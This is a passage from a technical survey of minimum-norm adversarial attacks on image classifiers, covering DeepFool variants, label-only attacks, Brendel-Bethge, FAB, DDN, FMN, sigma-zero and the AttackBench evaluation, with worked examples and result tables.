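> δ ← (δ·g / ‖g‖₂²) g.

This shortens the perturbation and usually restores the correct label, so the attack runs DeepFool again from the new point and repeats the cycle. In the curved example, the first correction replaces (0.5, 0) with (0.25, 0.25), where the margin is 0.25. The next DeepFool step leads to (0.325, 0.275), at a distance of 0.426. A second correction and DeepFool step reduce the distance to 0.411, close to the minimum.

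The table gives median ℓ2 distances, with the average number of gradient computations in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

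The correction reduced DeepFool's distances by 41 to 71% with less than twice the computation. On a robust MNIST network, ALMA reached a median distance of 1.26, compared with 1.37 for SuperDeepFool, but used about 20 times as many gradients. SuperDeepFool's perturbations were also still far from perpendicular to the decision boundary. On the larger network, where DeepFool's average cosine was 0.14, SuperDeepFool's was 0.72, or 44 degrees from perpendicular.

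Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also used SuperDeepFool for fixed-budget evaluation, in place of the targeted Auto-PGD inside AutoAttack. They scaled down any perturbation that exceeded the budget. The substitution reduced the number of gradient computations by 23 to 65% on six robust CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy was within 1.2 percentage points of AutoAttack's on four of the networks and about 4 points lower on the other two. Those two gaps are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that SuperDeepFool and Auto-PGD succeeded on almost the same images.

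### Attacks that use only labels

An attacker can also follow the boundary without gradients. The Boundary Attack (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) needs only the model's predicted label. It starts from an image that the model mislabels. At each step it tries a small random move that keeps the distance to the original image roughly constant, then a small move towards the original. It keeps the result if the label is still wrong and otherwise tries again, so the image moves along the boundary and gets closer to the original. Masking the model's gradients does not affect this attack. However, most of the random moves make little progress, and the attack typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands of queries on a photograph.

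HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, uses labels more efficiently. At a point on the boundary, it adds many small random perturbations and checks which ones produce a wrong label. To estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, it averages these perturbations after reversing the sign of those that left the label correct. It then moves in that direction, away from the correctly labelled side, and runs a binary search back towards the original image to find a closer boundary point. A typical run takes about a thousand to a few tens of thousands of queries.

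### The Brendel-Bethge attack

An attacker with full access to the model can compute in one backward pass the gradient direction that HopSkipJump has to estimate from many labels. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) combines this gradient with the Boundary Attack's approach of moving along the boundary. The resulting attack, usually called the Brendel-Bethge attack, starts from the closest image in the dataset that the model assigns to another class. It then finds a point on the boundary with a binary search of at most ten steps between that image and the original.

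From there, each step δ solves a small optimisation problem:

> minimise ‖x + δ − x₀‖, subject to b·δ = −margin(x), ‖δ‖₂² ≤ r, and every component of x + δ in [0,1].

Here x₀ is the original image, x is the current point and b is the gradient of the margin at x. The first constraint keeps the new point on a linear approximation of the boundary. The second limits the step to a trust region, a neighbourhood small enough for the approximation to hold. The distance can use the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. Brendel and colleagues wrote a fast solver for each, because general-purpose solvers were too slow and numerically unstable.

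In the linear example, the original image was (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the attack starts at the boundary point (0.5, 0) and can move 0.1 per step. It moves along the boundary through (0.42, 0.06) and (0.34, 0.12) to (0.26, 0.18), the nearest boundary point. Its distance to the original falls from 0.5 to 0.447, 0.412 and finally 0.4. The attack has no penalty weight to tune, and it stays near the boundary, where Brendel and colleagues expect gradients to be most reliable.

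They compared it with other attacks on 1,000 images per network, repeating each attack five times and trying up to 96 settings. The table shows results for four of the six networks. The ℓ∞ columns give the network's accuracy under attack at a single budget, which they chose so that the best attack reduced accuracy to roughly 50%.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner, median ℓ2 | Brendel-Bethge, median ℓ2 | PGD, accuracy in ℓ∞ | Brendel-Bethge, accuracy in ℓ∞ |
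| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 1.15 | 60.1% | 49.1% |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.09 | 1.07 | 32.1% | 31.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 | 0.72 | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.14 | 0.13 | 51.0% | 37.0% |

The Brendel-Bethge attack was far better on the adversarially trained MNIST network and only slightly better on the CIFAR-10 network. Its 14-point lead on ImageNet matters little in practice, because the budget there was 0.0006, less than a sixth of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. In ℓ1, its median distance on the adversarially trained MNIST network was about a fifth of EAD's.

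The ℓ2 version of the Brendel-Bethge attack needed only 10 to 20 queries to come close to its final distance, while the Carlini-Wagner attack often needed several hundred iterations. These counts use the best settings for each number of queries, so they exclude the tuning needed to find them. Tuning mattered less for the Brendel-Bethge attack. Making its trust region 100 times too large or too small worsened the results by less than 15%, while a learning rate wrong by a factor of ten worsened the Carlini-Wagner results by almost 50%.

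### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) starts at the original image, as DeepFool does, but takes the original into account at every later step. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed it for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Each iteration has five parts:

1. FAB linearises the boundary with each rival class at the current image and selects the nearest plane.
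2. It finds the closest point on that plane to the current image, and the closest point to the original image, allowing only valid pixel values.
3. It takes a weighted average of the two results. The weight on the original's projection is the current image's distance to the plane divided by the sum of both distances, with a cap of 0.1.
4. It extrapolates by making both steps 5% longer than the plane requires, which helps to cross the boundary, and clips the result to the pixel range.
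5. If the network mislabels the new image, FAB records it if it is the closest so far, then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there.

The second part matters for images with very dark or very bright pixels. In the linear example, the image (0.9, 0) has a margin of 1.2. DeepFool's ℓ2 step lowers both pixels, taking the second below zero. Clipping that pixel back to zero leaves a margin of 0.77, so DeepFool needs another step. FAB's projection leaves the second pixel unchanged, lowers the first by 0.4 and reaches the boundary in one step.

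The weighting moves the search gradually towards the original image. In the curved example, FAB's first step ends at a distance of 0.525. The second step puts about 5% of the weight on the original's projection and ends at 0.478, already closer than DeepFool's result. The weight is small near the boundary because the plane approximates the boundary well only around the current image, and the original is further away.

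After the last iteration, FAB refines its best example with a line search between that example and the original. It treats the margin as linear along the line and estimates where the margin reaches zero. If the margin is 2 at the original and −0.1 at the example, the estimate lies 4.8% of the way from the example back to the original. FAB checks the label there and repeats the estimate, using three forward passes in total. It can also restart from random points near the original. In a test on an adversarially trained MNIST network, the weighting, the backward move and the restarts each improved on plain DeepFool.

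### Many classes and the targeted version

An iteration of FAB nominally takes two forward passes and one backward pass. However, the attack needs the gradient of every class's logit to find the nearest plane, so both computation and memory grow with the number of classes. FAB therefore needs a lot of both on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

The targeted version fixes one rival class for the whole run, so it needs the gradient of only one logit difference, however many classes there are. Any wrong label still counts as a success. The first run uses the rival class with the highest logit, and further runs use the next highest. Croce and Hein report that the targeted version, run with several targets, almost always gave lower robust accuracy than the standard version on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, while the standard version was almost always better on MNIST. AutoAttack uses the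 targeted version.

### FAB and PGD at five budgets

Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD on nine networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. They used five budgets per network in each norm. In most tests FAB ran for 100 iterations and PGD for 150, so each run took about 300 passes. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over networks and budgets.

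| Datasets | Norm | PGD | FAB | Restarts for each attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 46.07% | 45.47% | 100 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 44.94% | 35.57% | 100 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 49.51% | 29.46% | 100 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 26.91% | 27.83% | 10 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 | 31.75% | 33.24% | 10 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ1 | 40.64% | 38.12% | 5 |

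One network accounts for much of FAB's lead in ℓ2. On an MNIST network trained for ℓ∞ robustness, PGD left 57.8% of images correctly classified at an ℓ2 budget of 2, while FAB left 0.2%. Without that network, PGD leaves an average of 42.95% of images correctly classified and FAB leaves 39.57%.

The better attack also depended on the budget. On the same MNIST network in ℓ∞, the two attacks were within a point of each other at a budget of 0.3, but at 0.35 PGD reduced accuracy to 13.8% and FAB to 23.8%. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of training, they were almost level at 2/255, but at 8/255 FAB reduced accuracy to 23.3% and PGD to 29.6%.

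Croce and Hein tuned PGD's step size for each norm but used only the cross-entropy loss. Their comparison did not include Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, so it does not show that FAB beats the best fixed-budget attacks. Very large logits again caused PGD with cross-entropy to fail on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, leaving robust accuracy at 90.2% for a budget of 8/255. Dividing the logits by a million and using a larger step reduced robust accuracy to 2.5%. FAB, which is unaffected by the scale of the logits, reduced it to 0.3% on the original network.

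FAB was also faster. With 100 restarts on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it took 12,093 seconds in either ℓ∞ or ℓ2, compared with 31,900 for PGD at all five budgets with no images skipped. Cutting the restarts to ten reduced FAB's time to 1,209 seconds and raised average robust accuracy under FAB by 0.7 points in ℓ∞ and 0.8 points in ℓ2.

### Boundary projection

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) introduces the boundary projection attack (BP), which is designed to find small perturbations in a few steps. BP first follows the gradient of the loss, taking larger and larger steps until the label changes. It then uses the remaining steps to reduce the ℓ2 distance to the original input.

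While the model misclassifies the image, BP sets a slightly shorter target distance and moves at right angles to the loss gradient to reach it. To a first approximation, this leaves the loss unchanged, so the image should stay misclassified. If the model classifies the image correctly again, BP sets a slightly longer target distance and steps along the gradient until the image is that far from the original. The changes in target distance become smaller towards the end of the run.

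In the linear example, suppose BP is at the boundary point (0.5, 0), which is 0.5 from the original image, and its target is 90% of that distance, or 0.45. The boundary point nearest the original is 0.3 away along the boundary, and BP reaches its target by moving towards that point until 0.206 remains. Each move needs only one gradient and a short formula, whereas the Brendel-Bethge attack solves an optimisation problem.

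BP also rounds the image to storable pixel values after every step. On ImageNet, with 100 steps, rounding only at the end gave an average distance of 1.43. Rounding at every step reduced it to 0.32, and adjusting the step lengths to allow for rounding reduced it to 0.28. Rounding has a large effect because the perturbations are so small. Spread evenly over a 299 by 299 colour image, a perturbation of length 0.28 would change each component by about a seventh of the gap between adjacent storable values, and rounding would erase it.

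Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks after 20 and 100 gradient steps. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance after rounding for successful attacks only, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. DDN is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts its budget at every step.

| Attack | Steps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD in ℓ2 | 20 | 1.80 | 0.66 | 3.63 (63%) |
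| PGD in ℓ2 | 100 | 1.74 | 0.60 | 1.85 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 5 × 20 | 1.94 | 0.56 (99%) | 1.70 |
| DDN | 20 | 1.40 (82%) | 0.63 | 1.18 (99%) |
| DDN | 100 | 1.41 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| BP | 20 | 1.45 | 0.49 (97%) | 0.35 |
| BP | 100 | 1.37 | 0.30 (97%) | 0.28 |

BP's advantage was clearest on ImageNet, where its average distance after 20 steps was smaller than DDN's after 100. On CIFAR-10, DDN did better with 100 steps, and BP failed on 3% of the images however many steps it took. The Carlini-Wagner attack had only 20 steps for each of five penalty constants, far fewer than its designers used. PGD used more computation than the table shows, because Zhang and colleagues ran it at several budgets and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

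## How do attacks shrink the budget while they run?

Boundary projection sets a new target distance at every step. The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), published a year earlier, also does this, but it needs no separate rule for moving along the boundary. As in an ordinary fixed-budget attack, each step follows the gradient of the loss and then rescales the perturbation to the current budget. The budget falls by a few per cent if the network mislabels the image and rises by the same percentage otherwise. Later attacks extended the idea to other norms.

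### DDN

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, wanted to avoid the penalty constant c of the Carlini-Wagner attack. On MNIST, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ from one image to another. DDN has no penalty. It repeats three updates:

> δ ← δ + α · ∇ₓ loss / ‖∇ₓ loss‖₂
>
> ε ← (1 − γ)ε if the network mislabelled the last image, and (1 + γ)ε otherwise
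>
> δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂.

DDN uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction and the predicted label only to set its length. It then clips the image to the valid pixel range, rounds it to storable values and keeps the closest adversarial example so far. Its loss is cross-entropy, so it can fail, as PGD does, on networks so confident that the gradient rounds to zero.

The step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run, while γ stays at 0.05. Rony and colleagues chose this value of γ because 100 reductions in a row shrink the budget from its starting value of 1 to about 0.006, or 1.5/255. At that size, rounding can leave a change of 1/255 in a single component, the smallest change possible.

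Near the boundary, DDN alternately lowers and raises the budget. In the linear example, the minimal ℓ2 distance was 0.4. A perturbation of length 0.42 in the best direction succeeds, so DDN shortens it to 0.399, which fails, and then lengthens it to 0.419, which succeeds. Each such pair of steps multiplies the length by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 0.9975, so the successful perturbations shrink by 0.25% at a time rather than 5%.

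The table compares DDN with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which ran up to 10,000 iterations for each of nine values of c. The times are for 1,000 images.

| Dataset | Attack | Median ℓ2 distance | Gradients per image | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 1.41 | 54,007 | 857 |
| MNIST | DDN | 1.45 | 100 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0.145 | 36,009 | 1,793 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 |
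| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | 0.398 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
| ImageNet | DDN | 0.323 | 100 | 594 |

DDN missed 0.4% of the ImageNet images with 100 steps and none with 300. Running it for 1,000 steps lowered the medians by only about 1%. Rony and colleagues also limited the Carlini-Wagner attack to 100 iterations and tuned it for each dataset, while DDN kept the same settings throughout. The Carlini-Wagner attack's best medians were then 1.64, 0.154 and 0.96. The difference was larger still for the hardest target class of each MNIST image. DDN always succeeded there, while the two short versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 32% and 70% of images.

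On ImageNet, DeepFool's median distance was 0.266, smaller than DDN's, although DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images. DDN's figures are for rounded images, and rounding may have increased its distance on a dataset where the perturbations are so small.

### Training on the nearest adversarial example

An attack that needs 100 steps is fast enough for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues trained their networks on the most damaging perturbation that PGD could find within a budget. Rony and colleagues instead trained on the closest adversarial example that DDN could find in 100 steps, capping the perturbation's length at 2.4 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. Most of the training examples should therefore lie close to the decision boundary, and training pushes the boundary away from the original images. Danskin's theorem does not cover this method, but Rony and colleagues argue that PGD only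 approximates the worst perturbation anyway, so the two methods should be compared empirically.

They attacked each network with DDN, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack and kept the smallest perturbation for each image.

| Robust accuracy | No adversarial training | Network of Mądry and colleagues | DDN training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ℓ2 budget 1.5 | 40.8% | 67.3% | 87.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 budget 2.0 | 9.2% | 38.6% | 74.8% |
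| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 0.1% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 1.0 | 0% | 24.4% | 39.9% |

The networks trained with DDN were also slightly more accurate on clean images. But the comparison does not show that training on the nearest adversarial example works better than training on the most damaging one, because Mądry and colleagues had trained their released networks against ℓ∞ perturbations, while the test used ℓ2, the norm that DDN minimises. A fair test would have included a network trained with PGD in ℓ2.

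The robustness itself held up well against later attacks. The CIFAR-10 network's claimed robust accuracy at 0.5 was 67.9%. According to Pintor and colleagues, the best evaluation had lowered it to 66.4% by 2021, and their own attack reached 65.5% on a sample of 1,000 test images.

### The fast minimum-norm attack

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends DDN's approach to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It lowers the margin instead of raising the cross-entropy, because the margin works better as a loss when the network is very confident. It also estimates its own starting budget.

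Until FMN has found an adversarial example, it treats the margin as linear and sets the budget to the estimated distance of the boundary:

> ε ← ‖δ‖_p + margin / ‖∇margin‖_q.

Here q is the dual norm, which is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attack, ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attack and ℓ∞ for an ℓ1 attack. In the linear example the gradient is (3, 4), so at the original image the formula gives 2/5 for the ℓ2 attack, 2/7 for the ℓ∞ attack and 2/4 for the ℓ1 attack. These are the exact minimal distances.

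After the first success, the budget changes by a percentage, as in DDN:

> ε ← (1 + γ)ε if the label is correct, and ε ← min((1 − γ)ε, ‖δ*‖_p) if it is wrong,

where δ* is the smallest successful perturbation so far. The minimum stops the attack from spending a step after a success on a budget larger than its best result. Unlike DDN, FMN reduces γ during the run by cosine decay:

> γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)).

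In a run of K = 1,000 steps, γ falls from γ₀ = 5% to 2.5% halfway through, 0.13% after 900 steps, and γ_K = 0.01% at the end. The swings across the boundary shrink accordingly.

The perturbation then moves by a step of length α against the gradient of the margin. FMN divides the gradient by its ℓ2 length whichever norm it is minimising, and α follows the same kind of decay. If the new perturbation exceeds the budget, FMN projects it back. In ℓ∞ and ℓ2 it uses the same projections as PGD, and the other two norms have their own:

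- In ℓ1, it moves all components towards zero by the same amount, stopping each at zero, until the total is ε. With a budget of 0.6, (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.4, 0.2, 0).
- In ℓ0, it keeps the ε largest components and sets the others to zero.

DDN always rescales the perturbation to exactly ε, whereas FMN leaves it unchanged if it is within the budget. Pintor and colleagues argue that rescaling every time prevents an attack from exploring in other norms, especially those that favour sparse changes.

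The table traces an ℓ∞ attack on the two-pixel image, with steps of length 0.3 and γ held at 5%. The minimal distance is 0.286.

| Step | Budget | Perturbation | Margin | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.286 | (−0.18, −0.24) | 0.50 | correct |
| 2 | 0.311 | (−0.311, −0.311) | −0.18 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.296 | (−0.296, −0.296) | −0.07 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.281 | (−0.281, −0.281) | 0.03 | correct |
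| 5 | 0.295 | (−0.295, −0.295) | −0.07 | wrong |
| 6 | 0.280 | (−0.280, −0.280) | 0.04 | correct |

The first budget is exactly right, but one step is too short to use all of it. FMN then estimates the distance again from the new point and gets 0.24 + 0.5/7 = 0.311, which is slightly too large because the gradient step changed the two pixels by different amounts. From step 2 onwards, the attack has an adversarial example, which it improves by raising and lowering the budget.

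FMN can also start from an image of another class, using the same binary search as the Brendel-Bethge attack.

### FMN on seven networks

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on 1,000 images each for four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks. Six of the seven networks had some form of robust training. Every attack got enough steps for at least 1,000 forward passes per run. They compared the attacks first by the best result for each image from 10 to 16 runs with different settings or starting points, and then by the results with one setting for all the images of a dataset.

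FMN's clearest advantage was in ℓ1, where it had the smallest median distance on all seven networks. It was also less sensitive to its settings. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, FMN's median distance was 2.95 with settings chosen for each image and 4.18 with the same settings for all images. The Brendel-Bethge attack's median rose from 5.81 to 49.83, and FAB's rose from 3.08 to 225.7.

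In ℓ2, FMN and DDN were close to level.

| Network | FMN, best run per image | DDN, best run per image | FMN, one setting | DDN, one setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, undefended | 1.41 | 1.46 | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 1.23 | 1.71 | 1.42 | 2.01 |
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 2.50 | 2.56 | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| MNIST, trained with proven bounds | 0.94 | 0.79 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
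| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra data | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with DDN | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

With the best run per image, FMN had the smallest or joint smallest median on six networks, but it usually led the best rival of any kind by 1 to 3%. With one setting, DDN did better on three networks and FMN on three. In ℓ∞, with the best run per image, FMN was within 3% of the Brendel-Bethge attack on every network. Pintor and colleagues accept that FMN only matches its rivals in these two norms. They suspect that some robust networks have noisy gradients or flat regions around the original image, which would hinder the attack's first steps.

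On two undefended ImageNet networks, FMN broke about 66% of the images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, and PGD broke about 62%. In ℓ∞, at a budget only a tenth of the smallest change an image file can store, FMN led PGD by four percentage points on one network and tied with it on the other.

### Tuning FMN for each network

FMN uses a particular loss, optimiser and step-size schedule, but other choices might suit a given network better. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) made these parts of the gradient step interchangeable without changing the budget updates. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) developed this into a full tuning procedure in *HO-FMN*.

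The user can choose cross-entropy, the margin or DLR as the loss. The optimiser can be plain gradient descent, Adam or its variant AdaMax. Plain gradient descent also needs a step-size schedule, which either follows the cosine decay or shortens the steps for an image when its loss stops improving. This gives 12 combinations. For ℓ∞ attacks, the new version uses the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, instead of dividing the gradient by its ℓ2 length.

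Mura and colleagues dropped the first-order estimate of the boundary distance because it would need an extra backward pass whenever the loss was not the margin. In their preliminary experiments, the estimate made the first steps more efficient but did not substantially change the final result. Their attack starts with an unlimited budget instead.

For each combination, the procedure runs 32 trials on images set aside for tuning. The first eight use settings spread over the permitted ranges. A statistical model then predicts the median distance for untried settings, and each later trial uses settings that are predicted to improve the result or whose prediction is very uncertain.

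Mura and colleagues tested the tuned attack in ℓ∞ on 12 robust networks from RobustBench, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. DLR was generally the best loss. Gradient descent with cosine decay and DLR ranked first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 networks. This combination differs from the original FMN mainly in its loss. The leading combinations were often almost equal, and on one network the best three had medians of 0.0481, 0.0482 and 0.0484.

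At the usual budgets, the tuned attack gave a lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks and all three ImageNet networks. Auto-PGD ran with cross-entropy and with DLR, and the comparison used the better result. But Mura and colleagues did not tune Auto-PGD for individual networks, and they switched off its random starts so that every attack began at the original image. Tuning one combination took 263 seconds on average, about 35 times as long as a single run of the attack. Tuning is therefore worthwhile for a thorough test of one network but adds a lot of time to a quick one.

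### σ-zero: adapting a threshold instead of a budget

FMN handles ℓ0 by keeping the largest components, but its gradient step takes no account of how many components change. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth function:

> ‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

An unchanged component contributes 0, a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91, and a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996. The sum is therefore close to the number of changed components when every change is either zero or large, and, unlike the count, it has a gradient.

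The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of components, plus a hinge on the margin. The hinge is like Carlini and Wagner's, but there is no constant to tune. The smooth function alone produces perturbations that change every component slightly, so after each gradient step σ-zero sets every component smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, which turns (0.6, 0.2, 0.05) into (0.6, 0, 0).

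The threshold replaces FMN's budget. It rises to remove more components after a success and falls after a failure. The adjustments start at 0.01 and shrink with the step size.

The table gives the median number of changed components after 1,000 steps.

| Network | FMN | Brendel-Bethge | σ-zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ∞ | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ1 | 52 | 34 | 32 |
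| ImageNet, undefended | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, trained for ℓ∞ | 58 | 31 | 23 |

The Brendel-Bethge attack came closest, but on the undefended ImageNet network it took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for σ-zero.

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with fixed-budget ℓ0 attacks, stopping σ-zero once its perturbation was within the budget. They tested ten networks at two or three budgets each, and σ-zero had the highest or joint highest success rate in 22 of the 26 cases. A sparse version of PGD was slightly better at all three budgets on one CIFAR-10 network, and a random search was better on an MNIST network at the smallest budget.

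### Auto-PGD with a moving budget

Auto-PGD adapts its step size but keeps its budget fixed. Scionis and colleagues modified it to also adapt the budget separately for each image, and called this version APGD_min. It gets its first budget from the same linear estimate as FMN. After a success, it shrinks the budget towards the size of the best perturbation, and after a failure it expands the budget. The percentages it uses for these changes follow a cosine decay.

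The attack changes two of Auto-PGD's rules. The step size scales with the budget, so when the budget falls by 5%, the steps also shrink by 5%. When the attack halves the step size at a checkpoint, it restarts from the closest adversarial example instead of the point with the highest loss, which is often well past the boundary. The ℓ1 version keeps the special gradient step and projection from an existing ℓ1 variant of Auto-PGD.

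Scionis and colleagues put APGD_min in a pool of seven attacks and used an algorithm to divide 12,000 queries per image among them. APGD_min received 9,000 queries in ℓ1, 7,500 in ℓ∞ and 2,900 in ℓ2, while DDN received none in ℓ2, the only norm it supports. The shares reflect what each attack adds to the others, so a good attack can receive nothing if the rest of the pool already finds the same perturbations.

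### What a moving budget gains and loses

Like other minimum-norm attacks, these each give a whole robustness curve in one run. Because they adjust the budget as they run, they also don't need the Carlini-Wagner attack's search over c, which multiplied that attack's computation by nine in the comparison with DDN. The user still has to choose a step size, and the results with one setting for all images show that this choice matters.

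The drawback is that many steps are irrelevant to a test at one budget. In the trace above, a tester interested only in an ℓ∞ budget of 0.32 has the answer at step 2, and later steps cannot change it. If the budget were 0.2, FMN would search at budgets of about 0.28 to 0.3 for the whole run, whereas PGD would search within 0.2 at every step. The difference doesn't matter in the linear example, because no adversarial example exists at 0.2. In a deep network, however, one might exist within the budget in a direction that FMN never tried.

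Early stopping reduces the number of queries. With a limit of 24 changed components, σ-zero used an average of 650 queries per image on the CIFAR-10 network trained for ℓ∞, compared with 2,000 for a full run. As with AutoAttack, early stopping saves no queries on images where the attack fails.

The remaining loss in strength seems to be small and to depend on the norm. Scionis and colleagues tested their combined attacks on 13 networks that they had not used to choose the combination. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, the attacks were slightly weaker than AutoAttack, leaving average robust accuracy 0.2 percentage points higher. In ℓ2 they were stronger, leaving it 1.5 points lower, even though AutoAttack could run all its fixed-budget steps at the budget being tested.

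## Which attacks are faster and stronger with equal computation?

Researchers usually compare attacks in papers that introduce a new one, and the new attack usually wins. These results are hard to combine because the papers use different networks and different measures. Papers on fixed-budget attacks tend to report the success rate at one budget, while papers on minimum-norm attacks report a mean or median distance, so a 95% success rate on one network can't be compared with a median distance of 0.10 on another.

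Researchers also choose the settings for the rival attacks they test. Carlini and Wagner gave their own attack 10,000 iterations for each value of the constant c. Dong (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, allowed it 100, and Zhang and colleagues allowed it 20, but all three sets of results appear under the same attack name.

Attacks that run for the same number of iterations can use different amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues recorded pass counts for untargeted FAB on CIFAR-10 that work out to two forward and nine or ten backward passes per iteration, so 100 iterations require more than five times as much computation as 100 steps of PGD.

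Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to remove these differences. It runs every attack on the same networks and images, with the same limit on passes, and has both families search for the smallest perturbation.

### Searching over the budget

A binary search over the budget ε turns a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack. If PGD breaks an image at ε = 1, each further run halves the search interval between 0 and 1, so ten runs narrow it by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If each run has 100 steps, with one forward and one backward pass per step, the search takes 10 × 100 × 2 = 2,000 passes, the same as a minimum-norm attack with 1,000 steps.

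AttackBench uses ten runs per image but does not assume an upper limit on the budget. It starts at a budget of 1 in ℓ2, 1/255 in ℓ∞, 10 in ℓ1 and 100 in ℓ0. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds. It uses the remaining runs for a binary search between the two.

In the linear example, the minimal ℓ2 distance is 0.4. The attack succeeds at budgets of 1 and 0.5 and fails at 0.25. The remaining seven runs narrow the interval between 0.25 and 0.5 to a width of 0.25/128, or about 0.002.

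The starting budget matters more when it is far from the minimal distance. In the same example, the minimal ℓ∞ distance was 0.286, about 73/255. Starting from 1/255, the attack first succeeds on its eighth run, at 128/255, and the last two runs narrow the interval to 16/255. For an image with a minimal distance of 12/255, the attack first succeeds on the fifth run, and the remaining five runs narrow the interval to a quarter of 1/255.

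The search can also go wrong when an attack misses an adversarial example that exists. If PGD does this at a budget of 0.5, the search tests only larger budgets from then on, so the distance it returns may be much too large.

This arrangement puts fixed-budget attacks at a disadvantage because the search runs about 200 passes at each of ten budgets. In an ordinary test at one budget, a tester could use all 2,000 passes at the chosen ε.

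### How AttackBench tests an attack

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from the original authors' code and six libraries: Foolbox, AdvLib, CleverHans, DeepRobust, TorchAttacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). All the attacks were white-box and untargeted, although one version of Auto-PGD tries several target classes internally and keeps the best result.

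They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images. The four ImageNet networks were an undefended one and three with adversarial training. The five CIFAR-10 networks were more varied:

- an undefended network
- a network that Wang and colleagues trained adversarially with extra data augmentation
- a network that Stutz and colleagues trained adversarially while calibrating its confidence
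- a network with a certified defence by Zhang and colleagues
- a network by Xiao and colleagues whose unusual activation function masks its gradients.

A wrapper around each network counts the forward and backward passes for every image. After 2,000 passes, it returns only correct labels and zero gradients, so the attack can finish without crashing but makes no more progress. The wrapper also keeps the closest adversarial example from the whole run. Some attack implementations return their last image instead, even if an earlier one was closer.

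Cinà and colleagues kept the default settings for every attack except most versions of Carlini-Wagner, which usually run far longer than 2,000 passes. They shortened these so that the whole search fits within that limit. With nine values of c, each value would get about 111 gradient steps.

### The optimality score

AttackBench first combines all the attacks into an imaginary best one. For each image, it takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found, and it draws a robustness curve from these distances. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this best curve reaches zero. The score for an attack on one network is

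> optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

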